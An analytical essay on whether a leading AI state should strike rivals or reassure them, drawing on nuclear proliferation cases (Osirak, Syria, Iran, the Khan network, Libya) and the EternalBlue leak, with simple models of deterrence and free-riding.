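A leading state could also try to make its rivals less afraid. Patell and Guest call this approach restraint. The United States would show that it would not threaten other countries' survival, even if powerful AI made that easy. They claim only that governments should weigh restraint against the alternatives, not that it is the best way to avoid war.

Patell and Guest find that many of the sacrifices a state could make to show good intentions would not prove them. An aggressive state would also spend a fortune on reassurance, because avoiding an attack now gives it the chance to dominate everyone later. If the sacrifice were large enough to make an aggressive state prefer war, a peaceful state would prefer war too.

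A penalty that the state suffers only if it breaks its word works better. The United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, knowing that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. But the loss would have to outweigh the gains from domination, and a state with powerful AI might be able to take the chips back by force. Patell and Guest also suggest weapons that can fire only after an enemy attack, and AI models that refuse to assist in violating another country's sovereignty. Nobody yet knows how to build such models reliably or how to prove to an adversary that no unrestricted version exists.

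Leaders can also change their minds, or voters can replace them. In Patell and Guest's model, a rival holds back only if the chance that a restrained leader turns aggressive is no greater than the rival's loss from preventive war divided by its loss from being dominated. If those losses are 15 and 100, the limit is 15%. If an attack works only 80% of the time, the limit rises to about 19%.

Leaks make this condition easier to meet. If two other holders each had a 50% chance of causing the same loss, the rival would hold back unless it thought the leader was at least 75% likely to turn aggressive. The rival would be no safer, but it would gain less by attacking. Patell and Guest also point out that reassurance doesn't have to last forever, because the rival may catch up. If the rival can copy models within months, the promise may have to hold only until it also has enough chips to use them.

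But a leader's promise of restraint does not bind someone who steals its models, and a rule built into those models does little if the thief can remove it. The leader's own agencies could also remove the rule from a private copy, so a rival would have to trust the people in those agencies as well as the model.

Restraint would also have to cover an attack by a leader defending its monopoly, which Burdette and Demelash consider more likely. Patell and Guest propose that the United States adopt a policy against striking first and give Congress more say over the use of force. The wording would determine which attacks were covered. One earlier war powers bill covered combat operations involving the armed forces that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. Such a rule might not cover a single night of bombing or a cyberattack on a follower's data centres.

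Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, rely less on trust. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter adversaries' AI-enabled weapons, whatever course the technology takes. Hardened and dispersed data centres would make an attack less useful to a rival that feared an American monopoly. Defences against hostile AI would also make the United States less dependent on keeping a monopoly.

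## What happened when states struck one holder of knowledge that others shared?

The US-led invasion of Iraq in March 2003 is probably the closest precedent for a war against one state while dangerous knowledge was spreading to others. The United States said it was disarming a state that wanted nuclear weapons. At the time, a smuggling network headed by Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, was helping Libya, Iran and North Korea acquire the means to make such weapons. The network mainly sold gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium for reactors or bombs.

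Khan had copied the technology that he later passed on. According to Laufer's *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (2005), he left a Dutch engineering firm in December 1975 with centrifuge blueprints and the contact details of nearly 100 suppliers. Pakistan first enriched uranium in 1978 and had enough for a bomb by the mid-1980s, about ten years after the theft. Khan's laboratory published technical papers with details that Western governments would normally have kept secret, and his network began selling to Iran in the late 1980s.

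Iraq was not a customer of A. Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network. Albright and Hinderstein's *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* describes how Khan offered Iraq centrifuges and bomb designs in late 1990. Iraqi officials suspected a trap, and later told inspectors that they had received nothing. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators found no active nuclear weapons programme. Attacking a state that has almost no chance of becoming a threat prevents almost no loss, so any benefit the war had in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons had to come from its effect on other states.

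### How Libya, Iran and North Korea responded

Libya gave up its programme nine months after the invasion. The country had been the network's most ambitious customer. It had a bomb design and had ordered 10,000 advanced centrifuges, enough to make uranium for about ten bombs a year. Albright and Hinderstein think Libya could have assembled the plant in four or five years, but Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who interviewed Libyan officials, calls the programme failing in the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb*.

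President Bush and Vice President Cheney credited the Iraq war with Libya's decision to disarm. Cheney pointed out that Libya announced the decision only days after American soldiers captured Saddam Hussein in December 2003. Jentleson and Whytock record in *Who “Won” Libya?* that others disagreed. Richard Armitage, Bush's deputy secretary of state, said the capture had nothing to do with the decision. Martin Indyk, who had led secret talks with Libya in 1999 and 2000, argued that Libya would have disarmed without a war.

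The order of events doesn't settle the dispute over why Libya gave up its nuclear program. Libya's intelligence chief approached British officials shortly before the invasion of Iraq, when about 250,000 American troops were already in the region. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) thinks that the troops must have had some effect, but that the Libyan leader, Muammar Qaddafi, was more interested in Western contracts and markets. Libya also kept buying nuclear equipment while it negotiated. In October 2003, Western governments intercepted a German ship carrying parts for 1,000 centrifuges to Libya.

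*They Will Laugh at Us*, a study of Libya's response to foreign pressure, finds that Qaddafi had taken American military threats seriously since 1986 without making any nuclear concession. It rates those threats as equally credible and severe in March and December 2003. Between the two dates, Qaddafi became more confident that Libya would escape punishment if it disarmed. Saddam's capture made him hesitate, and he went ahead only after another phone call with the American and British side. These ratings are one researcher's judgements from incomplete records, but they suggest that the Iraq war frightened Libya but was not enough to make it disarm.

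Intelligence probably mattered too. Tobey argues in *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* that what American and British spies knew persuaded the Libyans that they were unlikely to succeed in secret. By contrast, when the United States bombed Libya in 1986, Libya hid newly arrived nuclear equipment around Tripoli and carried on, because it believed Washington wanted to overthrow Qaddafi whatever he did.

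Iran's response was more ambiguous. It agreed in October 2003 to suspend enrichment, and American intelligence agencies later judged that it had stopped designing a weapon that autumn. They attributed the halt mainly to international pressure after Iran's secret work was exposed. American troops in two neighbouring countries may have added to the pressure. But Iran resumed enrichment in 2006, so any deterrent effect the war had on enrichment lasted less than three years.

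North Korea, by contrast, kept working toward a bomb after the invasion of Iraq. It had announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003, two months before the invasion, so the war can't have caused that decision. In April its government said Iraq's fate showed that a country needed a powerful deterrent to prevent an attack, but this may only have justified a policy it had already chosen. The same month, German authorities intercepted a cargo of aluminium tubing bound for North Korea, apparently for centrifuges. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006.

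All three states saw the same war, so the war alone can't explain why they reacted differently. Libya was far from a bomb and had much to gain from trade. North Korea was closer to one, and its artillery could already devastate Seoul. A strike may therefore discourage the holders furthest from success and spur on those nearest to it, though three cases are too few to establish a rule.

These demonstration effects can matter more than the strike's effect on its target. In the earlier example with three holders, striking one gains 10 and costs 15. Suppose the strike also changes each of the other two holders' chance of becoming a threat from 50% to r. The gain is then

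100 × [0.9 × (1 − r)² − 0.125].

If fear among the others lowers r to 40%, the gain is about 20 and the strike is worthwhile. If they work harder and r rises to 60%, the gain is only 2, and above about 63% the strike does more harm than good. If one of the two gives up and the other's chance rises to 75%, the gain is 10 again.

Attacking a state that has given up a weapons program can also change the lesson other states draw. In 2011 NATO aircraft helped Libyan rebels overthrow Qaddafi, and North Korea's government said the 2003 deal to end Libya's nuclear weapons program had been a trick to disarm the country before an attack. Braut-Hegghammer, in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (2016), thinks foreign states would have been much more reluctant to bomb a nuclear-armed Libya. Qaddafi's overthrow may make holders of other dangerous capabilities less willing to give them up.

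Governments broke up the Khan network without attacking its base. Bombing Khan's laboratory was never a realistic option, because Pakistan was a US ally with nuclear weapons. American intelligence had partly penetrated the network by 2000. After the ship's seizure and Libya's disclosures, the US secretary of state warned Pakistan's president that Washington would soon publish its evidence, and Pakistan arrested Khan. A container of centrifuge parts still reached Libya in March 2004, a month after Khan confessed, and the Libyans warned that more might turn up.

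### Air strikes on Iraq, Syria and Iran

The strikes on nuclear sites show more directly what bombing can remove. The delays in the table are estimates, and experts dispute most of them.

| | Iraq, 1981 | Syria, 2007 | Iran, since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who struck | Israel | Israel | Israel and the United States |
| What they hit | One reactor, destroyed before it started up | One reactor, wrecked before it started up | Several enrichment and research sites, badly damaged |
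| Knowledge that survived | Iraq's scientists | North Korea's reactor designers | Iran's engineers and centrifuge designs |
| Estimated delay | From almost none to 15 years | Unknown; Syria is not known to have rebuilt | A few months to two years from the 2025 strikes |
| Who gained without striking | The United States and, for a time, Iran | The United States | Iran's Arab rivals, though Iran attacked some of them |

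Eight Israeli aircraft destroyed the Iraqi reactor at Osirak in under two minutes. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, estimated that the raid delayed Iraq's nuclear program by up to 15 years. Reiter argues in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* that it caused no substantial delay, because the reactor was badly suited to making plutonium for bombs. The CIA thought the reactor could make 1 kg of plutonium a year, France 4 kg and Israel 8 kg. Even the most sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kg, so Iraq would have needed five years to make enough for one bomb if the CIA was right and less than eight months if Israel was.

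Iraq would also have had to divert the plutonium in secret. French technicians worked at the reactor continuously, and diverting enough for one bomb would have taken about 1,200 movements of highly radioactive rods. France could have cut off the fuel as soon as it noticed the diversion. Reiter therefore thinks inspections would probably have stopped the plan without a raid.

The raid on Osirak left Iraq with most of its nuclear experts and made Saddam more determined to use them. He released a leading physicist from imprisonment to work on a secret programme, which grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. The scientists switched to enriching uranium at hidden sites, and Soviet intelligence taught them how to disguise the buildings. Iraq kept admitting international inspectors, who could confirm that Osirak was in ruins while the new work went on elsewhere.

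Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, concludes that the attack started a covert weapons programme but forced Iraq onto a slower technical route. Reiter thinks Saddam had already ordered his scientists to build a bomb in 1979, but he relies on the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi physicist whom several others accuse of exaggeration. In either case, Iraq had made enough progress by 1990 that Braut-Hegghammer thinks it would have had the bomb by the mid-1990s if it hadn't invaded Kuwait. The invasion led to the 1991 Gulf War, after which inspections and sanctions kept Iraq from continuing.

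Other states benefited from Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor without taking part. Dick Cheney, the US defence secretary during the Gulf War, thanked the Israeli pilots for making the American campaign easier. Iran was at war with Iraq at the time of the strike and had tried to bomb the reactor a few months earlier, causing only minor damage. Saudi Arabia agreed to help pay for a replacement, but France declined to build one.

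The Syrian case is a clearer example of free-riding, because the United States got the result it wanted without bearing the risk. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, describes how Israel's prime minister asked President Bush in 2007 to bomb a reactor that Syria was building with North Korean help. Bush thought American aircraft could destroy it easily but feared the political consequences. Israel bombed it instead, and few governments complained.

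Syria depended on one building and on foreign expertise, which probably explains why one raid was enough. North Korea lost a customer but kept its knowledge and its own reactor, and it tested a second bomb in 2009. Nobody can say how long the delay would have lasted in peacetime, because civil war broke out in Syria four years later.

Iran was a much harder target because it had several important sites and its experts no longer needed Khan. In June 2025 Israel bombed its nuclear facilities and killed more than a dozen of its nuclear scientists, and the United States then bombed three sites, including a deeply buried enrichment plant. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that the strikes had delayed the program by a few months, while the Pentagon later said one to two years. Israel and the United States began a longer campaign in 2026. That August, Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli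 strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reported that key sites were badly damaged but that Iran might still have enough uranium, if processed further, for up to ten bombs.

Iran's stockpile is 441 kg, according to International Business Times' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Cannot Verify Iran's Underground Nuclear Plant* (2026). That is about 44 kg for each of the ten bombs, so attackers who destroyed 90% would still leave enough for one. They would also have trouble knowing how much they had destroyed. In June 2026 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the United Nations, had no information about the stockpile, according to the Associated Press's *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026). By November it didn't know exactly where an underground enrichment plant at Isfahan was or whether it contained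 nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026).

Iran's nuclear chief says home-grown expertise will allow the country to rebuild, according to *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026), by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. He has an incentive to sound confident, but the claim is plausible because Iran has spent decades building and running its own centrifuges.

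Saudi Arabia's King Abdullah had favoured raids on Iran years earlier, and Iran's Arab rivals may now be safer from an Iranian bomb. But Iran attacked data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, which shows that a state can suffer retaliation for a strike it took no part in.

### What the statistical studies found

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2009), political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. States were more likely to do so if they thought the target might use the bomb or become more aggressive. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter them.

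In the 2010 version of the study, a history of violent conflict between the two states strongly predicted attack. Another team later reran that analysis with the original data and code and got the same estimate. This confirms the calculation, but it can't show whether past conflict made governments more willing to strike or merely reflected a deeper hostility.

The result on retaliation offers an attacker limited reassurance because the study includes only targets without nuclear weapons, few of which could do the attacker much harm. Fuhrmann's later survey also finds that fear of the consequences helped to stop particular attacks. The United States held back from bombing China in the 1960s and North Korea in 1994 partly because a wider war would have been destructive. India approved a raid on a Pakistani enrichment plant in the 1980s but cancelled it at the last minute.

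In *Attacking the Atom* (2011), Kreps and Fuhrmann studied 16 attacks on nuclear programmes between 1942 and 2007 to see whether strikes work. Peacetime attacks modestly delayed the target's programme. Wartime attacks did less, often because the bombs missed or the attacker didn't know where the important sites were. During the Gulf War, for example, the United States didn't strike some Iraqi facilities because it didn't know about them.

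The successful attacks came well before the target was close to a bomb, when international law offers the least justification for attacking. Bas and Coe's model predicts that a government will wait until the last moment to strike. Waiting gives it better legal grounds but also gives the target time to train experts and build more sites.

The sixteen attacks also provide fewer than sixteen independent cases, because nearly all hit the German, Iraqi, Iranian or Syrian programmes. Both studies concern relations between attackers and targets. They do not measure whether an attack made other states abandon or speed up similar programmes, which is what a government facing many holders most needs to know.

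### The Shadow Brokers leak

In the case of stolen hacking tools, nobody needed scarce material. In August 2016 an unidentified group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing tools that security researchers traced to the US National Security Agency. In April 2017 it released one called EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Microsoft had issued a fix a month earlier, but many computer owners hadn't installed it.

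Four weeks after the release, a malicious program called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It locked their files for ransom and disrupted British hospitals. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. In June, hackers used the same tool in NotPetya, an attack on Ukraine that spread abroad. Both governments linked the hackers to Russia's military, and American officials put the damage at about $10 billion. Criminals also used EternalBlue to mine cryptocurrency on hijacked computers.

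The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a group now widely linked to China had used versions of some of the leaked tools since March 2016, five months before the Shadow Brokers appeared. Symantec thought the group had probably reconstructed them after observing an American attack. If Symantec's dates are right, this group would still have had its versions even if a government had stopped the Shadow Brokers on their first day.

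After April 2017, attacking any one user of EternalBlue would have left all the others with the tool. Microsoft's fix protected computers against all of them, including those nobody had identified, but only if the computers' owners installed it, and only against attacks that used the flaws it covered.

### How closely do these cases resemble AI?

A nuclear bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which few states can produce. Libya had a bomb design but could not use it without that material. Scarce compute limits the holder of an AI model less, since a few dozen chips are enough to run one copy of a large model. Chips also have many peaceful uses and are sold openly in much of the world, so they are harder to keep from a rival than weapons-grade uranium.

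The raid on Syria is a poor guide to a strike on China because China's AI developers have their own experts and many sites. Iran is a better comparison, since its knowledge is domestic and its attackers have lost track of important material. Osirak falls between the two cases. Israel destroyed the equipment that mattered most at the time, but Iraq's scientists found another method. An AI developer that lost its largest data centre might likewise rent machines abroad or find ways to train models with less compute.

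All three targets lacked nuclear weapons, so their cases are misleading about the losses that would follow a strike on China or the United States. The strike on Osirak killed 11 people, none of them Israeli. States seldom went beyond discussing attacks on nuclear-armed rivals. The Soviet Union considered bombing Chinese nuclear sites in 1969 but did not. Iraq did fire missiles at Israel's main nuclear facility during the Gulf War, but they landed well away from it.

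The Khan network spread nuclear technology much as experts, published papers and sales spread AI methods. But its customers needed years to go from designs to enriched uranium, which gave other governments time to find them. The network used workshops and suppliers in many countries, but Khan and the main providers of its technology were in Pakistan, so pressure on one government could greatly weaken it. Companies in China, France and the United States publish large AI models, and no single arrest or agreement would stop them.

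A leak of model weights would most resemble the leak of EternalBlue, a hacking tool that states and criminals were using within weeks. Fewer people could run a large model well, because it needs far more hardware than a hacking tool. But a model that can find flaws itself would be harder to stop, because defenders couldn't make it useless by fixing one flaw, as they can with a hacking tool.
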